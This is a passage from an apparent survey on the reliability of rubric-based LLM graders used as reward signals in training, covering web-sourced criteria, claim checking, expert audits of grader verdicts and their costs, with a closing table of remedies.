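When Shao and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning using these rubrics, its average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, and its HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 52.8. These gains reflect the whole training method, including separate rewards for searching and citing, so they don't show how often GPT-4.1-mini gave undeserved credit.

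Search can also bring errors into the rubric. If the top page gives an outdated dose, the criterion will require that dose, and a careful grader will reject the current one. Criteria based on what the policy finds during training are riskier still because the policy and its grader rely on the same pages. Shao and colleagues drop an added criterion when all answers in a batch get the same score on it. This keeps the rubric short, but it also removes criteria that the grader wrongly marks as met for every answer, and a human reviewer would want to see those.

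*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) attaches supporting evidence to each factual criterion, so the grader can compare a claim with a specific source instead of relying on a one-line summary. The grader scores each criterion from 0 to 4, but it gives incorrect content the same 0 as missing content.

GAMUT's rubrics also cite web pages, and Chen and colleagues did much more to guard against poor sources. After drafting a rubric, a language model reopened every page to check the quoted text, then researched the question again from scratch. Human annotators also visited the sources and removed quotations that didn't support the criterion. In the finished benchmark, 94% of the checks cite a supporting passage. This effort makes sense for 1,813 questions that many developers will reuse, but it would be expensive for a large training set.

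Even an accurate rubric misses errors that no criterion covers. To find those, a system can split the answer into separate claims and check each one. *SoK* reports on LeMAJ, which does this for legal answers by comparing every claim with the source material, without a reference answer. Its correctness scores correlated with lawyers' ratings at 0.26 on one data set and 0.70 on another, while a baseline that judged the whole answer at once reached only 0.02 to 0.08. Even so, a correlation of 0.26 is too low to rely on. Splitting answers into claims also raised the lawyers' agreement with each other from 0.77 to 0.88.

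Farrow and colleagues' medical checker also searches for evidence on each claim. Using such a checker to penalize a model during training would be risky until someone has measured how many of the claims it flags are true, because penalizing true claims would teach the model to leave them out.

Checking claims also doesn't show which ones matter. A wrong dose and a wrong publication year are both false claims, and someone still has to decide how many points to deduct for each.

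### What experts need to do

Experts can help most by putting the right answer into the criterion, but this takes time. *SoK* cites a Chinese legal benchmark that needed about three hours of expert work per task, including the rubric. Models can write such criteria with less expert work when they have a reference answer to copy from. For example, Gunjal and colleagues tell the model to name the correct option in multiple-choice questions ("Identifies (A)"). In the comparisons in *SoK*, rubrics that models wrote without a reference have been worse than experts' rubrics.

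The only real way to fix a criterion that asks for a mention is to rewrite it. GAMUT's instructions for writing rubrics forbid the verbs "explain", "describe" and "discuss", and require exact names, numbers and dates where they apply. The criterion "Discusses dosing" would break both rules. Grouping related criteria can reduce the incentive to earn points through mentions, but it doesn't fix a criterion that accepts the wrong dose.

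Experts' second job is to audit a sample of the grader's verdicts. To count false positives on criteria that reward content, they should sample criteria the grader marked as met and check whether the answer meets the criterion as written and whether what it says is correct. If the answer doesn't meet the criterion, the grader made a mistake, and regrading with the correct fact supplied will help show why. If the answer meets the criterion but is wrong, the criterion needs rewriting.

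Peng and colleagues estimate that the 500 hours of labeling for RuVerBench would cost about $24,500 at US rates. That is roughly $10 for each of its 2,458 criteria, including two independent labels and resolving disagreements. At this price, auditing 250 credited verdicts would cost $2,500, though physicians and lawyers would charge more. If a fifth of those verdicts were undeserved, the audit would estimate that share with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

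A sample of this size can show roughly how often a common error occurs, but it can't reliably rule out a rare one. If experts check 100 verdicts and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the grader could miss many dangerous doses in a training run with a million answers.

Audits can also show where a grader is good enough to use. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* compares open-weight graders with human raters on 631 German student answers in economics and medicine. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved the raters' agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. A developer could let the grader handle those and have people grade the other 12. But the researchers tried 523 prompt configurations, so the best one may have done well partly by luck. They still consider checks against human ratings necessary.

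*SoK* reports that human reviewers in such checks tend to move toward a grade they have already seen, so they should reach their own verdict first. It also notes that developers have to repeat the audit when the model changes, because updates have shifted a grader's severity by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Sending only uncertain cases to people may save less work than developers hope. In one calculus exam that *SoK* cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined system was as accurate as human graders. This approach also misses errors the AI grader makes with high confidence, so an audit should also include some randomly chosen cases.

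Between audits, a developer can test the grader with altered answers whose correct scores are known. *SoK* recommends removing a decisive reason, which should lower the score, and adding an invented legal authority, which should not raise it. A paraphrase should leave the score unchanged. For a medical rubric, an equally simple test would be to change a dose of 500 micrograms to 5 mg.

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence | What remains |
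|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reading | Separate scores for coverage, satisfaction and support | PubMedQA accuracy rose by 6.0 to 20.4 points with the full method | The grader still produces all three scores |
| Careless reading | Strict prompt | Balanced accuracy changed by −9.2 to +11.8 points | It makes some graders worse |
| Careless reading | Quotations checked by a program | A proposal without a measured gain | A genuine quotation can be false or out of context |
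| Careless reading | Programs for computable criteria | ReVeR chose correctly in 81% to 83% of pairs, compared with 71% before training | Most claims about medicine or law are not computable |
| Missing knowledge | Correct answer in the criterion or a reference | GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it had answered wrongly | The answer has to be right and up to date |
| Missing knowledge | Criteria written from web searches | Average benchmark score rose from 53.9 to 65.6 with the full training method | Poor sources produce wrong criteria |
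| Criterion asks only for a mention | Exact wording that states the required content | Experts can pass "5 mg" under "discusses dosing" but not under the stated dose | Errors on points that no criterion covers |
| Errors that no criterion covers | Checking each claim against evidence | One checker found 78% of planted medical errors | It also flagged 55% of unaltered answers |
| False statements cost no more than omissions | Penalty for contradictions | With four errors in ten checks, the score falls from 0.60 to −0.14 | The grader has to notice the errors |
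| Unknown | Expert audit of credited verdicts | About $10 per verdict at RuVerBench's rates | Small samples miss rare errors |
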